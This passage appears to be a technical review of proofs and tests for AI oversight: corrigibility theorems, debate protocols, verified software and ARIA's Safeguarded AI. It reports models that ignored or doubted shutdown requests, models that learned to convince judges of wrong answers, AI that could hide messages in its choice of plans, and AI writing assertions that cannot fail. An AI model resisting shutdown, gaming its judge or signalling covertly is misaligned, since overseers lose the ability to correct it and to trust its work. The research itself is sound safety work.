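A developer who knows what people believe when they see a given log can correct for those beliefs. In four small tests, this correction led to the optimal policy in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the developer could not fully learn from the feedback how much the human minds the suppression. The correction also requires an accurate account of people's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proves a guarantee for a more flexible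 version, but only if the assumed model of human beliefs covers the true one.

### Deference as a higher-ranked aim

In the off-switch game, the AI defers only because it expects the human's answer to be useful. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference an aim in its own right. The AI has five aims, in order of priority: to defer, to keep the off switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid irreversible effects and to do its task. It maximizes a weighted sum of them, with weights α₁ to α₅. The condition for deference is

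2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

where the value of the task lies between −B and B. The left side is what the AI loses by not deferring, and the right side is the most it could gain in truthfulness, low impact and task value. In a single round the AI therefore always defers, however noisy or uninformed the human is. In the example with +10 and −10 and a human who answers at random, it accepts a task value of 1 instead of 2. In the File Deletion Game, if it sends no message, it gets 1 instead of 7/4. A car built this way would also wait for the toddler's decision.

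An AI that defers can still produce a bad outcome. Nayebi proves that the expected task value is not negative under two further assumptions. The first is that the human switches the AI off whenever, given what the human knows, the action is worth less than a shutdown. The second is that an immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. A human who answers at random violates the first assumption, so noise can still make the result harmful even though it can no longer stop the AI from deferring.

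Real systems would have to learn these aims from data. For one round, the probability of a violation is then at most a constant times the error in the learned aims and in the AI's planning. But the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, which would include errors like Carey's sign error, and developers can't establish that maximum by testing a sample.

The theorem for several rounds is much weaker. It discounts rewards by a factor γ per round and requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round. That reward is more than 4α₄, while one of the margins is at most α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9, far from the usual values just below 1. For T rounds, the bound on the probability of a violation also contains the factor

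1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

With γ below 1/9, this factor is over 400 million for ten rounds, so the bound is informative only if the errors are extremely small. The true risk may be far lower than the bound, but the theorem does not show that. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions.

### Shutdown requests to trained models

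All these theorems assume an AI with specified beliefs and aims, but training may produce different ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late stage of one model's training. The late version broke an explicit promise in 9% of tests when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early version's rates were closer together, at 24% and 40% respectively. A game in which the AI's aim is fixed can't represent such a change.

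*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop when told to. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of unfinished tasks and gave seven models a way to check the sender's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one programming benchmark, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

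Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. In 22% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model put the task first, much like the fixed-goal AI that the off-switch game was meant to improve on. In another 39%, it called the request suspicious. These stated reasons may not be what caused the models' behaviour.

In the game, only the human can press the switch, so the robot has no reason to suspect that a shutdown request is false. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance with shutdown requests on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%. They also planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read during their tasks. Fable 5 stopped for 1 of 32 false requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Gemini had ignored only 4% of the genuine requests when there was no signature check.

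## Proofs about debate when human judgement is random

The human in the off-switch game judges one action at a time and can still be wrong. Much of what AI systems produce is harder to judge. A contract or a large program may have thousands of parts, more than anyone has time to check. Debate is a proposal for supervising such work. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which of them wins. Developers would train both systems to win, hoping that telling the truth is the best way to do so.

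*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess this last point and can ignore most of the other arguments about the two places.

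### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard questions this way. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, debate gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time.

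Suppose debater A claims to know the state of a simulated machine after a million steps. A also has to give the state after 500,000 steps. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of the simulation contains an error, and debater B picks a half that does. A then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues point out that the simulation protocol also needs every step to have a single correct result. If the simulation contains noise, A can choose the random outcomes. Asked to simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin, A could report 100 heads. B can't name an impossible step, because any toss may come up heads, even though the whole run has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. Fixing all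 the random numbers in advance would make the simulation deterministic again, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they left the stochastic case open.

### Checking one step of a written argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solves a version of this problem and drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only moderately more computation than the task itself, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The task is a list of instructions, some of which require asking a person a yes-or-no question, such as whether a study has a clear flaw.

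In the deterministic version, every question has one fixed answer.

1. A carries out the whole task and writes down the result of every step.
2. B does the task too, and names a step that A got wrong.
3. The judge looks up the earlier results that this step depends on and checks only this step, with at most one question to a person.

The honest side always wins. If A's final answer is wrong, some step does not follow from the earlier ones, and B can find it by doing the task. If all of A's steps are right, any step B names will pass the check. The judge asks no more questions for a task of a billion steps than for one of a hundred.

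### Small errors that add up

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. If 70% of reviewers would call a study flawed, neither "flawed" nor "sound" is a wrong step. Debater A can only be wrong about the probability, and a small error there is hard to detect.

Suppose a plan has 100 parts and passes only if reviewers approve every part. They approve each part with probability 0.98, independently, so the plan passes with probability 0.98^100, or 13%. A claims that the probability is 0.997 for each part, which would give 74%. Each claim is off by only 1.7 percentage points, but together they make a likely rejection look like a likely pass. Asking 20 reviewers about one part would not reliably show whether A is right. All 20 would approve it 67% of the time if the true probability is 0.98, and 94% of the time if it is 0.997.

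In a task with T steps, errors of about 1/T per step can be enough to change the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the task to be K-Lipschitz continuous, which means that if no answer probability shifts by more than ε, the probability of the final outcome shifts by less than Kε. For the plan with 100 parts, raising every probability from 0.98 to 1 raises the chance of a pass by 87 percentage points, so K has to be at least 43.

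### The repaired protocol

The stochastic protocol replaces A's written results with stated probabilities.

1. At each step, A states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole part. If the result is at most A's stated probability, the answer for this step is yes.
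3. B may stop the debate at any step by objecting to A's probability.
4. If B objects, the judge puts that one question to many people and compares the share of yes answers with A's figure. B wins if the two differ by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise A wins.
5. If B never objects, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A wants to leave out a study and puts the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it at 0.75. If the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.75, they add up to 1.37. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.37, which is below A's probability, so the study counts as flawed. Unlike in the simulated coin tosses, A cannot choose the noise here, because the result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. If B objects, A wins only if about three quarters of the people asked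 find a flaw.

The proof sets a tolerance of about 1/d, where d = 150K. An honest B almost always catches larger errors, so a dishonest A can get away only with smaller ones. The debate then amounts to running the task with people whose answer probabilities differ from the real ones by less than 1/d. Under the condition on K, this difference changes the probability of the outcome by less than K/d = 1/150.

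The honest side now wins with probability at least 3/5, whereas it always won in the deterministic version. Most of this drop comes from the randomness of human judgement rather than from the debate. The theorem covers tasks that would give the right answer with probability above 2/3 if real people answered every question. The debate lowers that 2/3 to about 0.63, which is rounded down to 3/5 in the theorem. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises the probability of a right answer to about 98%.

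Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized the stochastic theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source. Its constants differ from those in the paper, which recommends trusting the Lean ones.

### The price in human answers

When B objects, the judge collects 192 · d² · ln 100 (about 20 million × K²) answers to the disputed question. The table applies this formula to three tasks that each involve 100 human judgements.

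| How the task is decided | Smallest K | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| By one judgement, picked at random | 1 | 20 million |
| By majority, if each answer is yes with probability 0.7 | 3.5 | 240 million |
| All must be yes, each with probability 0.98 | 43 | 37 billion |

These numbers do not grow with the length of the task as long as K stays the same. But debate saves human effort only if the task would otherwise need more human judgements than the check does, which means more than 20 million with these constants and K = 1. For plans in which every part must pass, K grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, so debate never saves human effort.

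The constants are probably much larger than necessary. With K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, or about 0.17 percentage points, whereas an opinion poll of about 1,000 people is accurate to within 3 percentage points. A tighter analysis might show that precision closer to the poll's is enough.

The honest debater, A, must also predict people's judgements very accurately. With K = 1, the proof requires A's probabilities to be within 1/1,200 of the true ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a less accurate debater could be enough. They also leave open what happens when people are systematically wrong. The theorem defines the right answer by what people would say, so if 90% of reviewers overlook a certain flaw, an honest A has to put the probability that a reviewer finds it at 0.1, and the debate will usually repeat the reviewers' mistake.

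### Arguments with an error nobody can find

In these protocols, B must point to an error, which is not always possible. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

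The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

The judge can't side with whoever says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Random checks help little when the argument is long. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time.

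The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by making A write out the full argument in steps that B can check. This limits them to answers for which such an argument exists and is short enough to write down. An expert may be justifiably confident for reasons that come from long experience and are very hard to explain to a layperson.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives B a different task. A, now called the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. B, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a person answers the remaining question. The prover earns a reward in proportion to B's error, but only if it named the right direction.

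Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. B gives each a probability of 90%. The prover can only guess, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where B is off by 0.1. If the same thing happens one level down, B is off by 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing from the false argument, even though B never found the error.

However, B can attack a correct argument in the same way, by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that small doubts cannot overturn. In the paper, an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This requirement serves much the same purpose as the condition on K.

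If a claim is true only when all ten of its subclaims are true, ρ is 10, because a single error placed at random makes each subclaim wrong with probability 0.1 but always makes the conclusion wrong. A claim that depends on a majority is more stable. If six of nine studies find that a drug works, at least two of those six must be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 3.

Stability determines how quickly training can work. With nine subclaims per level and five levels, searching at random for an error takes about 9^5, or 59,000, debates before one of them gives a useful signal. With ρ = 3, it takes about 3^5, or 243. However, the bound on B's computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 134 million when q = 9, so each claim must have very few subclaims.

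The protocol fails safely when an argument is unstable, because a dishonest prover still gains little on average from a false claim, though an honest prover may lose with a true one. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step ruins them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such steps in Lean instead. The guarantee covers what training rewards on average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

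The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as coauthors. The corrected 2025 theorem still assumes that the human gives one fixed answer to each question, and its probabilities describe B's uncertainty. The 2023 theorem does cover random answers, but it requires the argument to be written out in full, which the 2025 theorem does not.

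In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to deterministic judges and all-powerful debaters, and ask how little the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. A writes down the value of every gate, and B gives the address of a wrong one. The judge reads the address and the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a billion gates, this is 33 bits. Letting the judge make random choices does not help in the main case the paper considers, and the paper does not cover a judge who misreads a bit. Comparing 33 bits with 20 million answers gives a rough idea of how much more input a debate needs when judgement is random, though better constants would narrow the gap.

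### Tests with real judges and models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether people are good enough judges. They ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, chosen so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

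Before the debate, then, most answers were wrong, and repeating a vote cannot correct an error that most voters share. The debate corrected some of these errors, though no theorem guaranteed this. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That fall may be due to chance.

The proofs also assume that B can recognize a wrong step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Adding a critic helped in three pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Being better at solving the problems was therefore not enough to make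 the critic helpful, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Another assumption is that training leads to the honest strategies in the proofs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with training on the true answers.

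This worked only when the team limited the critic's replies to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticism. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times per debate and averaged the votes. Averaging reduces random error, the kind that the 2023 theorem handles, but does not remove a consistent preference for long replies.

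Early results for prover-estimator debate are less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

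## Specifications, world models and the limits of proof about the real world

The theorems about debate assume a certain kind of judge, and the experiments show how far real judges can differ from it. Software gives more direct evidence of how proofs fail in use, because other people have tried to break programs that engineers had proved correct.

### Bugs around verified code

A distributed system is a program that runs on several servers, which exchange messages to keep their copies of some data consistent. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with a computer-checked proof. They found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols (the rules by which the servers agree on the data), despite searching for protocol bugs for more than eight months.

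Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The table shows what triggered the shim layer bugs.

| Trigger | Bugs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The network duplicates a packet | 1 | Clients see an effect without its cause |
| The network loses a packet | 1 | Clients get out-of-date results |
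| A request arrives in pieces | 1 | The server crashes |
| A client sends unusual input | 2 | The server runs extra commands, or hangs and corrupts its storage |
| A server crashes | 2 | It cannot restart, or it loses data |
| The operating system reports an error during a restart | 1 | The server ignores its saved data |
| One server falls far behind the others | 3 | Servers crash or stop responding |

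The duplicated-packet bug was in Chapar, which is supposed to guarantee causal consistency, meaning that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues used the bug to break this guarantee.

1. Client A stores the value "NA" under the name "key" and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to client C's server. The server applies the old update again, so "key" goes back to "NA".
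4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA", and so sees an answer to a request that no longer seems to exist.

Before applying an update, a Chapar server checked that it had already applied every update on which the new one depends. An old update passes this check. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, where the check is enough, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose, repeat or reorder packets.

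This is the same mistake as assuming that a robot that chooses to move north always ends up one cell further north. A designer can fix it without using probabilities, by modelling the network as an opponent that may repeat or drop any packet and proving that the servers work correctly whatever it does.

Other bugs came from limits that the proofs did not cover, such as available memory. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code called itself once for each entry that another server was missing. When that server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory.

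The specification bugs caused no wrong results in the existing servers, but they would have let faulty versions pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never covered this. In one of Chapar's client programs, an assertion repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

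Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. The absence of protocol bugs is stronger evidence, since Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature unverified systems have many of them. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, also had no bugs in its shim layer. The team then built a testing toolkit that repeats packets, interrupts disk writes and causes similar disturbances. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so ordinary testing of the assumptions would have caught most of what the proofs missed.

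### A verified program under attack

A more recent test had a similar result. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

In April 2026, the kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent ran the program on about 106 million automatically generated inputs over roughly 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, which is unusual for a program of this kind.

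It did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The header of a 156-byte archive can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tries to allocate that much memory without checking the figure, and crashes.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It computes this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2^64 − 1, so for n = 2^64 − 1 it reserves only 23 bytes. It then allows the program to write far more than that. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date.

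kirancodes.me compares the result with a 2011 test of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which the verified optimization steps had no bugs and the unverified front end did. In all these cases, proof removed a class of errors and the remaining failures were in whatever the proof took for granted.

Users of verified software therefore need to know what its proofs assume. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the operating system kernel seL4, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for one family of processors. The proofs show that programs running on the kernel cannot interfere with one another or learn information without permission, and the announcement links to a list of the assumptions. Engineers can test most such assumptions, or rewrite the relevant component and verify it too. Both are much harder when the assumptions are about weather, machines or people.

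### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to advanced AI systems that act in the physical world. Its approach combines a world model (an environment model in the sense used so far), a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

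Suppose an AI plans how much electricity each power station should produce over the next hour. The specification is that no power line may carry more than its rated load. The world model describes how demand can vary and how electricity flows through the grid. The verifier tries to prove that the plan keeps the risk of an overload below the permitted limit. If it succeeds, the plan goes ahead; otherwise, a simpler and more cautious system takes over.

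A gatekeeper of this kind can be used without trusting the AI or understanding how it works, but its guarantees depend on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though not the whole world, and that it allow for more than can really happen where feasible.

### The objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small language model has far too many parameters for current verifiers, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. Rounding does undermine some proofs about neural networks, though verifiers can account for it with extra work. The objection about size is weaker against a gatekeeper that checks a finished plan without looking inside the AI that wrote it. It applies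 again if the AI's output is itself a neural network, such as a controller for the grid.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. A little probability theory makes this objection precise. If δ limits the risk of harm when the model is right, and q is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then

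P(harm) ≤ δ + q

If δ is one in a million and q is 1%, the limit is about 1%. Improving the proof until δ is one in a billion barely changes that limit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Andrew Dickson makes related points in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length. Dickson argues that proofs can cover only simplified representations of the world, that a model also needs detailed data about the world's present state, and that any guarantees would hold for short periods at best. For example, engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars verified that the lander's software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the lander would survive the landing or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

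Both critics discuss a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. According to Hatfield-Dodds, this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers do not know what much of human genetic material does, and predicting the effects of a new sequence would require quantum chemistry far beyond current methods.

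### Models that allow for more than can happen

The reply to these critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be sound without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49, and that bound may be enough for a safety proof. Such a model can give probabilities for some quantities and only ranges for others, so it doesn't require complete data about the starting state.

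For DNA, the reply suggests proving only that a virus cannot enter human cells. This would mean checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a whole body. The check would be strict enough to also forbid some useful gene therapies. This problem is much easier than the one Hatfield-Dodds describes, but the specification is also narrower, since a virus that destroyed wheat could satisfy it.

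The less a designer knows, the more a cautious design has to forbid. When the opponent in a shield could make the brakes fail every time, the shield never allowed the ledge robot to move. A world model that permits any outcome is certainly sound, but it would block every plan. A useful model has to exclude some outcomes, and each exclusion is a factual assumption that may be wrong.

Developers could also learn the world model from data instead of writing it by hand. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews work on such models and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not show they are safe to use. On the one-row ledge, a model that leaves out slipping predicts 99.9% of the robot's moves correctly, but it can still be used to certify a fatal patrol as safe.

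*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore calls for learned models that a verifier can analyse and whose error developers can measure. If the model's probability for any set of next states is never wrong by more than ε, its probability of an accident within T steps is wrong by at most εT. To limit this bound to at most 1 percentage point over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most 0.00001. The limit on ε must hold for every action in every state, including the dangerous ones on which there is least data.

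The reply accepts some limits on the approach's scope. It does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what is safe to say in open conversation. It also excludes systems with chaotic dynamics and problems that depend on what individual people do. It names electricity grids and supply chains as better candidates, since the science behind them is well understood. The remaining disagreement is about how many important problems suit the approach.

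### Short horizons and hidden messages

A safety guarantee is easier to prove for an hour than for a year because less can change in an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The risk still accumulates over repeated approvals. If the chance of failure is limited to 1% each day, the chance of a failure within a year can still reach 97%.

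The black-box simplex architecture does not require a proof that the advanced controller is safe in general. The verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. If it could not, the backup takes over at once. This approach is close to model predictive shielding and has the same weakness, because both rely on the model to predict what the backup could achieve.

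It also requires a safe state that the backup can reach. A warehouse robot can stop where it is, but an aircraft has to land first, and switching off a power grid's controller may cause a blackout.

A capable AI might also use its approved plans to send hidden messages. If 1,024 plans would pass the verifier, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. The reply proposes requiring a second proof that the approved solution is the only one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Many practical problems have no unique solution, so a weaker version of the requirement would limit how much information the choice can carry.

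### How a monitor checks the model

A run-time monitor compares the world model with what actually happens. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives the comparison automatically from the environment model used in the proof.

1. The monitor records the present state and the control that the machine is about to apply.
2. From the environment model, it has a formula that describes every next state the model allows.
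3. After the step, it measures the new state and tests whether the formula holds.
4. If it does, the step is one that the proof covers, and the controller carries on.
5. If it does not, the machine has done something the model excludes, and a backup controller takes over.

ModelPlex also checks the controller's decision before it takes effect, so the controller doesn't need to be verified. The formulas are short, and evaluating them takes far less time than repeating the proof.

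A monitor can detect that the model was wrong about a step only after that step has happened, which may be too late. Suppose a robot drives towards the edge of a loading dock at 2 metres per second. In the model, the brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, so it can stop within 1 metre. The controller therefore starts to brake 1 metre from the edge. But the floor is icy, and the robot slows at only a quarter of the assumed rate.

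The monitor measures the speed every tenth of a second. At the first reading after the robot starts to brake, the model allows at most 1.8 metres per second, but the measured speed is 1.95. The monitor raises the alarm immediately, with 0.8 metres left, but the robot needs 3.8 metres to stop on this floor, so it goes over the edge at about 1.7 metres per second. No earlier reading could have revealed the ice, because the robot had not yet used its brakes.

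The backup controller has the same problem, since its safety proof relied on the same brakes. A fallback helps only if its proof uses weaker assumptions than the proof that has just failed. The designer could instead have the robot test its brakes briefly 5 metres from the edge. The alarm would then come with 4.8 metres left, which is enough.

Errors in a stochastic model take longer to detect, because a single unlikely event does not contradict the model. Suppose the model of the two-row ledge gives a slip a probability of 0.001, while the true value is 0.01. One slip is weak evidence of the error, but three slips within 300 steps would be convincing, since the probability of this under the model is only about 0.4%. The robot takes about 300 steps on average to slip three times, and its risk of falling in that time is about 3%, so the monitor will usually raise the alarm before a fall. On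 the one-row ledge, the monitor cannot do this because the first slip is a fall.

Monitors are most useful where small deviations come before large ones and there is time to react. They cannot detect changes that no sensor measures. They also check the model rather than the specification, so a virus that harms wheat would raise no alarm if it behaved as the model predicted.

### ARIA's change of direction

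The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could manage critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

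The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to a broader set of tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

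ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by replacing vulnerable software with verified versions.

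ARIA's £20 million funding call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that defenders can win in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine. This excludes tricking people, misconfigured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical leaks such as a chip's power use. According to the call, the possible behaviours of code can in principle be fully described, so a proof can rule out every flaw an attacker could exploit. It cites the American programme HACMS, in which verified systems withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The call estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

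The call also states that specifications may be incomplete, threat models may omit real attacks, and trusted components may fail. Its teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to the code in Android phones.

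ARIA says it moved from power grids to software because of the growing threat from AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback that software projects provide. Critics could still take the move as an admission that physical systems are too hard to model. But the programme has not abandoned stochastic systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theoretical work on supermartingale certificates and on a general framework for stochastic models, and Ammann's thesis still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. The programme is due to end in 2027, however, so it is unlikely to settle whether gatekeepers can work for complex physical systems.

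### What cheap proofs change

The main obstacle to verification used to be the amount of work it took. ARIA puts the effort for seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years, and in practice effort has tended to grow faster than program size.

AI has quickly changed this. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general language models wrote verified programs from a given specification for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, but only 27% in Lean. The ten agents that wrote lean-zip also produced its proofs on their own. A small program checks each step of such proofs, so nobody has to read them line by line or trust the AI that wrote them.

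Compression is an ideal case for this method. Everyone agrees that decompressing a file should give back the original, the theorem is short, and it needs no model of a physical environment. The safety of a power grid has none of these advantages. In the inequality P(harm) ≤ δ + q, making proofs easier to produce helps achieve a small δ but does not directly reduce q. Ammann expects that, as proofs become abundant, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them.

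When proofs take little effort, software developers can remove many assumptions altogether. The developers of Chapar and lean-zip could already have proved things about Chapar's network code or lean-zip's archive reader, but they had spent the effort elsewhere. With easier proofs, they can verify these parts too, and then the compiler and the processor, leaving one fewer component to trust with each layer.

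Proofs that take little effort to produce can also be used to test specifications. Fonseca and colleagues disabled one function of IronFleet and found that the program still passed verification. An AI could make thousands of such changes and report each one that the specification fails to rule out. It could also retry a proof with each assumption removed in turn, to show which ones the conclusion depends on. A person would still have to judge whether the reported changes matter, as in the disagreement with IronFleet's developers.

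If an AI writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, the checker gives much less protection. An assertion that can never fail, like the one in Chapar's client, is easy to prove, and an AI rewarded for completed proofs has a reason to write such assertions. The reply to the critics therefore advises against fully automating the world model. It recommends that AI suggest parts of the model and find counterexamples, while human experts remain able to audit the whole.

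Computation cannot replace missing observations. However many theorems an AI proves about the ledge, 1,000 moves without a slip still leave an upper limit of 0.0037 on the slip probability. To lower that limit to 0.00037, someone has to make about 9,000 more moves on the real ledge without a slip, or find something in the wheels' design that makes slipping impossible.
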